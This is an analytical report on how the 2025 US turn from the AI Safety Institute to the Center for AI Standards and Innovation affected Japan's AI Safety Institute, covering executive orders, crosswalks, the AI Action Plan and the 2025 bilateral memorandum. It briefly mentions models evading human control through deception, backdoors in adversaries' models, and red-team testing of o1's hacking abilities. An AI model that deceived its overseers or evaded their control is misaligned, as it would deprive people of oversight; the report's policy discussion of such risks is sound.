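# How the US Turn from AI Safety to AI Standards and Innovation Affected Japan

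## The two institutes and their work together before 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in July the White House published an AI Action Plan that put innovation, exports and national security first. Japan had set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024, and the two governments had begun to work together. How much these changes could affect Japan depended on what each institute was and what they shared at the time.

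An AI safety institute is a government office whose technical staff study the risks of advanced AI, test models, write guidance for developers and users, and compare methods with similar offices abroad. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" that grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. None of the three had regulatory powers, so they could advise a company and examine its product if the company agreed, but they could not forbid a release.

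The American and British institutes concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley defined these models by comparison with the best models of the day, so a frontier model may be well behind the best models a year later.

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model by a government body or another outsider before its public release. The American and British institutes ran one on OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the testers had the model for a limited period and examined its skills in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They asked it questions, gave it tasks to complete with software tools, and had scientists probe it by hand, then compared the results with those of earlier models from OpenAI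 and Anthropic. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model solved 35%. On the British institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, o1 scored 36% and the best earlier model 46%. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release and called them preliminary.

Testing a model before its release requires a developer willing to share it and specialists who can judge which answers are dangerous. To test OpenAI's o1, the US institute borrowed specialists from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and two other federal bodies.

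### The American institute

The US AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and standards. NIST launched it at President Biden's direction, following Executive Order 14110, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte and others tried in 2024 to establish the institute in law and fund it through an appropriations bill; in February 2025 Obernolte was still promising to bring back legislation. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signatories of a letter that asked Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024),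 a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Congress had not done so by 1 January 2025, so the US AISI still rested on executive action, which a new president could redirect without a vote in Congress.

The US institute was small. *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, a piece by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, puts the institute's funding for fiscal 2024 at $10 million, while CSIS puts the British institute's funding at about £50 million a year. Estimates of the US institute's staff differ. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen people in October 2024, while the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), in an overview dated 6 January, gave about 30, with a target of around 80.

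The US AISI's influence came from agreements with AI companies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a release of 29 August 2024, announced one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after their public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies in close collaboration with the British institute, the only foreign partner the release mentions.

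The US AISI's work already included national security under Biden. A 2024 presidential memorandum instructed the institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. That November, it began leading a new taskforce on the national security risks of AI, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. In its account of 2024, J-AISI noted that the US had widened the scope of AI safety to include national security.

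### The Japanese institute

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced J-AISI in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and the government launched it on 14 February 2024. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, interprets this speed as a sign of Japan's interest in international standards, much more than of alarm at home. In Ichikawa's account, the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about AI as a threat to human survival, and the government has long preferred "soft law", meaning guidelines that companies follow voluntarily. By Ichikawa's count, only 2.5% of the sentences in Japan's 2022 AI strategy dealt with governance, against 26% on the American government's AI website, though the comparison is rough because the two texts differ in kind. Japan mainly wanted AI governance to be interoperable, with different countries' rules fitting together well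 enough for a company to work under several of them at once.

Ten ministries and agencies and five government-affiliated organisations founded J-AISI. The ten include the Cabinet Office, the economy and foreign ministries, the National Police Agency and the Ministry of Defense. Four of the five organisations are research bodies, and the fifth is the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). A council in the Cabinet Office discusses important matters, and J-AISI's steering committee reports to it. A secretariat inside the IPA does the daily work and has separate teams for planning, frameworks, technology, security and standards.

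In January 2025 this secretariat had about 30 people, some of them part-time, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). Most were on loan from companies and ministries, and the rest were IPA staff. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, was also chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Japan. The institute acknowledges in the report that this arrangement had drawbacks. Limits on civil servants' terms of employment made it harder to hire AI specialists. The involvement of many agencies slowed decisions, and staff of this "virtual organization", as the report calls it, had to work under different rules for handling information.

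Each country had perhaps thirty people working on AI safety, but they did different jobs. J-AISI described itself as "not an R&D organization". Its task was to survey the field, examine evaluation methods and draft standards. In September 2024 it published two guides, both also in English. One explains what to check when evaluating the safety of an AI system. The other covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. J-AISI wrote the guides for companies that develop or provide AI systems, which were to do the evaluations themselves.

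J-AISI joined a red-teaming exercise in Singapore in November 2024, in which Japanese universities and research bodies evaluated how large language models behave in different languages and cultures. But its report on the year records no agreement with a developer for access to unreleased models, and it describes evaluating models together with companies as something the British and American institutes do. Araujo and colleagues had placed Britain and the United States "upstream", where people invent the tests, and expected Japan to be "downstream", taking up other institutes' research and evaluations through international partnerships. A downstream institute has more to lose if other institutes stop sharing this work, but only if they had begun to share it.

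### What they had produced together

The two institutes worked together less than the word "partner" suggests. CSIS's October 2024 list of agreements between institutes includes an American memorandum of understanding with Britain and an American dialogue with the European Union's AI Office, but nothing similar with Japan. Ichikawa notes that when the American and Japanese governments discussed AI governance, they mostly talked about cooperation through the G7 and the OECD. Their economic and foreign ministers had also encouraged NIST and the IPA to work together.

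The main bilateral products were two crosswalks, which are tables that match the terms and requirements of one country's guidance with those of another's. A company that already follows one country's guidance can use them to see how much of the other's it meets. The crosswalks matched the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary January 2023 guide to identifying and managing the risks of AI systems, with the AI Guidelines for Business, which two Japanese ministries published on 19 April 2024. Neither document came from a safety institute, and the matching began in January 2024, a month before J-AISI existed.

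NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, released on 30 April 2024, compares American and Japanese terminology. In the row on safety, the American term is "safe", which means that an AI system should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The Japanese term is "safety", which means that businesses that develop, provide or use AI should not harm the lives, bodies or property of the people involved with it. Both cover injury and property damage, but the American definition describes a state of the system, while the Japanese one describes a duty of the business. The Japanese guidelines mention the environment only in a more detailed provision. A note also refers to "human-centric", a Japanese principle that forbids businesses to violate human rights. A company that has satisfied NIST's definition can use this row to see what it has covered and what it should still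 check for Japan.

Some rows have a definition from only one side. The Japanese guidelines did not define resilience, explainability or privacy. NIST's framework did not define "human-centric", "fair competition" or "innovation", which the Japanese guidelines treat as matters for every AI business. Innovation was therefore an explicit principle in the Japanese text nine months before the change of government in Washington.

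NIST's *Crosswalk 2* followed on 18 September 2024 and compares the two texts' recommendations on 39 topics. For 33 of them the entry is "No differences noted". The other six entries describe differences in emphasis more than conflicts. For example, NIST's framework recommends red teaming against hostile attacks, while the Japanese guidelines only mention the danger. NIST's framework also covers how to shut a system down safely, while the Japanese guidelines cover what to tell people afterwards. According to a footnote, "No differences noted" means no major conceptual difference, so topics with smaller differences can still get this entry. Privacy gets it, although the first crosswalk had found no Japanese definition of privacy.

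J-AISI also valued the exercise because other countries' guidelines and several international standards already had crosswalks to NIST's framework, so a match with NIST gave Japan an indirect match with all of them. J-AISI based its own two guides on this work as well. In July 2024 it published a Japanese translation of the framework, after checking with the US Commerce and State Departments that both sides would read the text the same way. This work required no access to models or confidential findings, and it aligned Japan with a NIST document that was older than either institute.

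Both institutes also belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a NIST fact sheet, lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the US AISI as first chair. The members agreed to cooperate on research, good practice in testing, common ways to interpret test results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. They also agreed that risk assessments should meet six conditions, including reproducibility.

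American, British and Singaporean experts led the Network's first joint test, a trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model for general knowledge, one type of hallucination, and ability in several languages, and found that small differences in method could change the results. In San Francisco, Japan and Singapore co-chaired the session on multilingual evaluation. Members and charities promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The fact sheet lists money from the American, Australian and South Korean governments, but none from Japan.

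### What Japan meant by AI safety

Members of the Network used "safety" to mean different things. CSIS describes the US AISI as concerned only with advanced systems. The institute tested for abilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or misuse biology, though it also wrote guidance on fraud and sexual abuse committed with AI-generated images.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) defined AI safety more broadly. In its report on 2024, it described AI safety as a state in which people keep AI safe and fair to reduce harm to society, protect privacy against misuse of personal data, secure systems against attack, and make systems transparent by allowing verification and providing suitable information. The harm may be physical, psychological or economic, and the definition is based on a "human-centric concept". It covers catastrophic risk, but also a recruitment program that treats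 women unfairly, even if the program isn't a frontier system.

The definition's elements are the first six principles of the April 2024 Guidelines for Business: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Its breadth was therefore not a reaction to the change in US policy, although the report is dated 5 February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked the executive order.

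Both institutes also linked safety to innovation while Biden was still in office. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AISI, said in August 2024 that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". The Japan AI Safety Institute's overview of 6 January 2025 opens with the government's innovation strategy of June 2024, whose first heading is faster AI innovation and second is AI safety. Above these headings, J-AISI wrote that "AI safety is an essential requirement for an environment that encourages innovation."

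## What Washington changed in 2025 and what it left in place

The American decisions of January, June and July 2025 had different legal effects, and much of what they changed applied only to American agencies and companies.

### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

On his first day in office, Trump revoked 78 of President Biden's executive actions at once, including the AI order. The reasons he gave in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) concern diversity programs, the border and climate policy, not AI.

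Biden's order had contained over 100 requirements for federal agencies, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The heaviest part for companies was a duty to report. The order told the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's part in national defence, to require regular reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are general-purpose models capable enough to pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Developers had to report their training plans, their protections against attack, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and the results of their red-team tests. Until Commerce set other limits, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

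The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed regulation, would have written this duty into the Commerce Department's rules. Companies would have reported every quarter, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposal relied on the executive order and the Defense Production Act. The Act remained in force after 20 January, but the president's instruction to use it this way was no longer in effect.

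Some of the lapsed provisions directly concerned foreigners. Biden had told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. Such a rule could have applied to a Japanese company renting American computing power. He had also told the State Department to expand its work with allies on AI, and Commerce to plan how to promote AI standards abroad. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework was to guide that plan, which could cover terminology and risk management, the subjects of the two crosswalks with Japan.

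Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended continuing duties but did not undo finished work. The order had given NIST 270 days to write its main guidelines, and that period ended in July 2024. The revocation also did not affect the AI Risk Management Framework. Congress directed NIST to create the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing. Trump could still order NIST to revise it.

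On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three presidential advisers were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Other work could continue. Trump singled out only two documents for revision, both budget-office memoranda to federal agencies. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. The replacement has no provision on allies, although Biden's order had a section on work abroad.

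### Why the US AISI survived

Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not abolish the US AISI because the order had not created it. In the order, Biden assigned the work on guidelines and testing to the Commerce Secretary and NIST, in sections that do not mention an institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute separately, the same week Biden issued the order, and said it would support the department's responsibilities under the order. The department repeated this in February 2024, in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, and added that it had acted at Biden's direction.

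Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an analysis by an advocacy group, concludes that Commerce had set up the institute under its own longstanding powers. Staff could therefore continue working until Trump told the department otherwise. The official texts support this conclusion, and both January orders include a clause preserving departments' legal powers. But the institute had lost much of its stated purpose. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025), published the day after the revocation, described the institute's future as in doubt.

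The institute had one more source of authority, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Axios's *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that Biden had used the memorandum to make the institute the government's "primary" contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after release. On 20 January, Trump left the memorandum in place but ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due within 45 days. In late February, Axios's sources named three Republican senators, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, among those who had pushed back against "gutting the agency".

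In the spring of 2025, partners such as J-AISI still had an American counterpart, which kept its voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But nobody outside the administration could know what the government would ask it to do next.

### The Commerce Secretary's new task list

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AISI would become CAISI and assigned it six tasks (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The table lists them beside the tasks the department announced in November 2023.

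| Subject | US AISI, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Facilitate standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models | Write guidelines on the security of AI systems; help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models; provide test environments for researchers | Lead unclassified tests for risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
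| Outside partners | Work with industry, universities, government and civil society | Serve as industry's main contact in government; make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | No task |
| Foreign AI | No task | Assess adversaries' systems, including for backdoors; follow the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition |
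| Other governments | Align work with similar institutes in allied and partner countries | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; help ensure US dominance of international AI standards |

The institute had moved further by the end of 2024 than the left-hand column shows. Its staff were already making voluntary agreements and testing for cyber and biological risk when Lutnick asked for both. Assessing adversaries' systems and resisting foreign regulation were new tasks.

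Lutnick's list also omits a model's ability to evade human control through deception. Biden's order had named this as one of three dangers that could make a model "dual-use," along with help with weapons of mass destruction and help with cyberattacks. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. These are only examples, so the instruction does not rule out work on loss of human control, but a danger that is hard to demonstrate in advance fits it poorly.

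Lutnick complained in the statement of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In the next sentence he promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a commentator at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. The complaint also doesn't fit the US AISI well, because the institute could not regulate anyone and its guidance was voluntary.

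The institutional form hardly changed. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that CAISI would continue to operate within NIST. The centre also gained no firmer legal basis, because its list of duties came from a Commerce Secretary and any Commerce Secretary can rewrite it. The American Institute of Physics reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who had tried to put the old institute into law, promised to do the same for CAISI through a "Great American AI Act". In July 2026 a bill with nearly the same name was still a discussion draft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

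### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025. In his foreword, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The recommendations, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI policy documents, range more widely than the foreword, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan does not bind companies or foreign governments. It sets out what the president wants federal agencies to do, and they still need money and legal powers to do it.

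The plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. Japan had translated this framework and matched it with its own guidelines. The plan does not ask NIST to remove safety, privacy or risk management. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, so that part of the recommendation leaves NIST little to remove. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of progress up to 27 August 2026, mentions no revised framework, although it could not verify the status of 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations.

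CAISI appears throughout the plan. The White House wanted it to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. It also wanted CAISI to help other agencies run their own evaluations and respond to AI incidents, and to recruit leading researchers. The White House justified testing American models partly on competitive grounds, arguing that because the United States leads, risks found in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have.

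The plan also has a section on research that AI safety specialists would recognise as part of their field. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. The White House therefore proposed a research program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The House Science Committee's paper explains "control" as ensuring that AI systems remain under human control, a subject Lutnick did not mention in his examples seven weeks earlier. The White House argues for the research on the grounds that the military cannot rely on unpredictable systems.

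In the plan, allies are mainly customers and partners in export control. The White House wanted to sell the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". Groups of companies would propose packages to the Commerce Department. Federal agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would help arrange the deals. Buyers would have to meet US-approved security requirements. The White House warned that if the United States did not supply these countries, they would turn to its rivals.

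The tone is harsher on export controls. The White House says allies should adopt American controls on sensitive technology and should not "backfill" by selling China what American companies may not. If allies backfill, it recommends using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The White House also wants new controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines, in addition to those on major systems.

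The passage on international bodies lists the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union, among others. It supports cooperation among like-minded countries but says that too many of these efforts have promoted burdensome regulation, "vague 'codes of conduct'" at odds with American values, or standards shaped by Chinese companies. It recommends that the State and Commerce Departments argue in such bodies for governance that favours innovation. The recommendations do not mention the Network of institutes that the United States had launched eight months earlier.

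### Abandoned, or narrowed to national security?

Some observers saw the new name as a retreat. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described a shift away from the term "safety" and towards rapid development. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, went further and described the change as a move from a vision of AI governance built on long-term risk and public accountability to one that puts innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". Officials partly supported these readings when they said that dropping "safety" reflected a shift in focus to innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

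Others saw the renamed institute as essentially the same. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI, with evaluation of safety and vulnerabilities continuing. An earlier bill lends this view some support. In 2024, under Biden, the House Science Committee passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which proposed a similar evaluation centre and also left "safety" out of its title.

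CAISI's later work makes it hard to maintain that Washington abandoned safety. The Wilson Center's audit lists published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, made jointly with the British institute, of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The administration would not have needed these tests, or the research on control, if it had lost interest in dangerous capabilities. But all three evaluations are of Chinese models, so they are better evidence that CAISI can test models than that it presses American companies to make theirs safer.

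The idea that the focus narrowed to national security has more support. The Congressional Research Service describes an "apparent shift in focus" from AI safety, such as building human values into systems, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. This seems a fair description of the government as a whole, since Biden's order had also dealt with labelling AI-generated content, preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and respecting human rights when AI is used abroad. But the distinction does not fit CAISI neatly, because testing whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon protects people from the model's users rather than protecting the model from outsiders.

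The institute's focus was already relatively narrow. In January 2025, Bloomberg Law described its main focus as risks to public safety and national security. Lutnick and the White House removed some of the broader social tasks of 2023, but they mostly added work on Chinese models, international competition and foreign regulation. CAISI therefore studies a narrower range of harms, but its job as a whole did not narrow and became more commercial and diplomatic.

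The clearest loss was mandatory reporting. Under Biden, developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training and test results. From January 2025, the government relied on what they agreed to share. Cooperation was still voluntary in June 2026, when Trump signed an order on pre-release review that, Axios reported, gave CAISI no role.

### Where an ally would feel the changes

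For an institute like J-AISI, the most important change was that Washington stopped collecting the reports developers made under Biden's order. The order did not provide for passing these reports to allies, so Japan lost no right to them, but Washington no longer had them to share. From 2025, Japan could receive an American finding about an unreleased model only if the developer chose to cooperate and CAISI chose to pass the result on. Nothing in Lutnick's list forbids this, and CAISI's work with Britain on Kimi K3 shows that it could still cooperate with a foreign institute, but such cooperation was no longer one of its announced tasks.

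US changes reach Japan more slowly through technical guidance. If NIST revises the AI Risk Management Framework, Japan's translation and the two crosswalks will refer to an outdated text, and officials will have to check them line by line. Deleting three subjects should leave most of the 39 topics in the second crosswalk intact. A larger rewrite could also disrupt Japan's indirect match with other countries' guidelines.

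Japan's preference for voluntary guidelines was a diplomatic advantage, because it gave CAISI and the State Department fewer rules to object to than binding regulation would have. But Japan and the United States had mostly discussed AI governance through the G7 and the OECD, and the White House now named both in its Action Plan when it complained about burdensome rules and codes of conduct. The G7 had produced a code of conduct for AI developers under Japan's presidency in 2023, and the Commerce Department had praised its own Secretary at the time as a leader in shaping it. The Action Plan does not identify which codes the White House objects to, so Japanese officials could reasonably wonder whether the G7 code was one of them.

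Washington could put the most pressure on an ally through trade. Japan could decline an American AI package, but the Foreign Direct Product Rule applies whether or not the other government agrees. Controls on chipmaking sub-systems would matter a good deal to Japan, whose companies make such equipment. A year later, both the export program and the controls had advanced less than the plan's wording suggested. According to the Wilson Center, by 27 August 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to the export program but had not publicly named a priority package, and the administration had made no major revision to the Biden-era controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

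## How the bilateral partnership was redefined

The *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, which Japan and the United States signed on 28 October 2025, gave J-AISI and CAISI a joint task. A year earlier, CSIS had listed no agreement between the two institutes. Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the memorandum in Tokyo during President Trump's trip to Asia. The five-page document covers AI, telecommunications, medicines, quantum technology, fusion and space. The institutes appear in the seventh of its eight points on AI, after points on exports and the protection of sensitive technology.

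### The clause on the two institutes

The governments referred to "advancing and refocusing the partnership" between the institutes. They gave the institutes a shared mission of promoting AI innovation and expected them to pursue it by helping to build "a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem". They listed three ways to do this: best practices in metrology, the development of industry standards, and a better understanding of "both advanced AI models and sector-specific applications".

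"Refocusing" implies an earlier focus, but the governments did not say what it was. The two crosswalks of 2024 were already close to standards work, so the word describes the change in CAISI's mandate better than any change in the two countries' joint work.

In the shared mission, innovation is the goal and a secure, trustworthy ecosystem is the means. J-AISI describes its own purpose differently. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), it studies evaluation methods and standards "in order to realize safe, secure, and reliable AI", and through this work aims to "both address risks and drive innovation". J-AISI could agree to promote innovation without changing its position, but the joint mission does not mention addressing risks. A project that might delay a product would therefore be harder to justify under the memorandum than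 one that helps companies adopt AI, though it could still be justified, since finding a dangerous flaw also helps make AI trustworthy.

The phrase "secure and trustworthy" matches the title of Biden's executive order except that it omits "safe". In the memorandum's section on AI, "safety" appears only in the Japanese institute's name. The omission may have limited effect, because NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) counts safety among the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Institute staff who use "trustworthy" as NIST does can still work on safety. But the governments neither defined the word nor referred to the framework, so both institutes would have to want to read it that way.

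The clause on metrology, the science of measurement, sets no limit on what the institutes measure, so they could apply it to hacking or biological weapons as well as to translation. It covers the work of finding out why test results differ. If both institutes tested the same model on the same 40 hacking challenges and got different scores, they would need to know how many attempts each had allowed, which software tools the model could use, what counted as a solution, and how much the score varied between runs before they could attribute the difference to the model. The institutes could still agree on a method without sharing their results.

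Industry standards are voluntary technical rules that companies and national bodies mostly negotiate in committees. J-AISI's standards team already helped run the Japanese side of the international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, so this part of the clause required little new work. It could also cause friction, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CAISI to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, while J-AISI plans to promote what it calls Japan's first international standard. The memorandum does not specify whose proposal the two would support if they disagreed.

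The phrase on advanced models could most easily cover the work that the US AISI used to do, because a joint evaluation of a frontier model would improve "understanding" of it. But the governments said this understanding was meant "to drive continued AI adoption", and the phrase does not entitle either institute to access a model, a developer's test results or the other's unpublished findings.

The clause does not mention testing before release, hacking or biological risks, AI incidents, loss of human control, exchanges of staff or the Network, although both institutes belonged to the Network. Little of this is a loss compared with the bilateral work of 2024, because J-AISI's account of that year records no bilateral testing of unreleased models either. The memorandum covers the kind of work behind the crosswalks in a separate point on "mutual understanding of guidelines and frameworks", which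 aims to harmonise practices where applicable but does not assign the work to any agency.

### Non-binding and unfunded

The memorandum creates no legal rights or obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Either side can leave by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. In practice, a government that loses interest can simply do nothing instead of giving notice. J-AISI cannot demand a meeting or a test result under the clause, and each institute has to staff and fund joint work from its existing budget. Onoda signed for the Cabinet Office, which steers J-AISI, but Kratsios's office does not run CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

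Non-binding documents of this sort are normal in science diplomacy, so the memorandum's legal form is weak evidence of how serious Washington was. Staff, money and a named official in charge would be better evidence, but the clause on the institutes provides none of them. In *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, McKenzie (2025) reports that Cole Donovan, a former State Department and White House science official, compared the new memoranda to statements on quantum cooperation from the first Trump and the Biden administrations. Donovan thought that they could lead to significant collaboration with enough support, but that new projects might have to pass each side's full proposal and review process, so "it could be years" before anything tangible appeared. The State Department had also closed the office that oversaw thousands of scientific cooperation agreements.

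### An American template or a Japanese choice?

The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* describes the clause as narrower than it is in the signed text. South Korea signed its own deal that week, and the White House described the Korean institute's future work in the same words it used for Japan's.

| Subject | Signed text, Japan | White House summary, Japan | White House summary, South Korea |
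|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the partnership | "Advancing and refocusing" | "Refocus" | "Refocusing" |
| Stated purpose | Promote AI innovation through a secure and trustworthy ecosystem | Advance American interests through coordinated AI exports | Advance American interests through coordinated AI exports |
| Measurement and standards | Best practices in metrology; industry standards development | "Metrology and standards innovation" | "Metrology and standards innovation" |
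| Advanced models | Improve understanding of them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Uses in particular sectors | Improve understanding of them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The summary omits the parts of the Japanese clause that could most easily support safety work. It does not legally change the signed text, but it is a reasonable guide to what the White House wanted from the institutes.

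The identical wording for two countries is good evidence that the new direction came from Washington. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* likewise describes joint work on metrology and standards between CAISI and the Korean institute. Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. Sign 'Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD)'* reports that South Korea, like Japan, also agreed to develop an innovation-friendly policy framework and to cooperate on exports across the full range of AI technologies. McKenzie found both deals very similar to one Britain signed in September.

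Washington adapted the deals to each country. The White House wanted South Korea to reduce burdens on technology companies and remove barriers to certain ways of hosting data, but its summary of the Japanese deal contains no such demands. According to Digital Watch, the Korean deal also covers "safety standards", so negotiators could still use the word "safety" within the template.

This evidence suggests that the general direction came from an American template, but it doesn't show that every phrase did. Japanese officials may have asked for "trustworthy" because it suited them, or they may have found it in the American draft. J-AISI was already working on standards and had linked safety to innovation during the Biden administration, so it could accept an American text that described much of its existing work. Japan's signature therefore doesn't show that it changed its policy to please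 Washington.

### Kratsios in Tokyo

In a speech on the day of the signing, Kratsios explained why Washington wanted such deals. "We reject global governance of AI innovation," he said, adding that he hoped bilateral agreements like the one with Japan would become "the foundation of a future of shared security and prosperity". McKenzie reports that Kratsios also called Japan a trusted technology partner, "including for the American AI ecosystem", and presented the deal as part of the AI Action Plan's diplomacy.

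This was awkward for the Japanese government, which had pursued AI governance mainly through the G7 and the OECD, neither of which the memorandum mentions. But Kratsios did not ask Japan to leave them, and the Japanese government did not act as if it had to choose between them and the United States. In January 2026, J-AISI and the Cabinet Office held an international forum on trustworthy AI that, like the G7's AI process, was named after Hiroshima.

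### What the institutes have done together since

J-AISI's report of 31 March 2026 covers the Japanese fiscal year in which the two governments signed the memorandum. It names the United States once as a partner in bilateral or group discussions, in a list of eleven partners that also includes Malta, Kenya and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The report does not give dates or subjects for the discussions with the United States or identify the American agency involved. Some of these discussions may have taken place at meetings of the Network.

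J-AISI also studied how American organisations, mainly in finance, combine AI governance with managing cybersecurity risks. The study closely fits the memorandum's phrase about particular sectors, but J-AISI did it with an American research firm. J-AISI then presented the results to Japanese ministries.

The report gives more detail about visits to Europe, where J-AISI staff discussed conformity assessment (checks on whether a product or organisation meets a standard) in Luxembourg, Britain, Switzerland, Germany and France. It describes no similar trip to NIST, although the memorandum's standards clause would cover this sort of subject. One simple explanation is that the EU's AI Act depends on technical standards that European committees were still writing, and Japanese companies that sell in Europe will need to know what those standards require.

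J-AISI lists no joint publications, tests or guides with CAISI apart from the Network's work. It also doesn't mention the October memorandum, though it gives a separate heading to the memorandum it signed with the American company Anthropic the next day. The reason may be bureaucratic, since the Cabinet Office, not J-AISI, signed the October memorandum.

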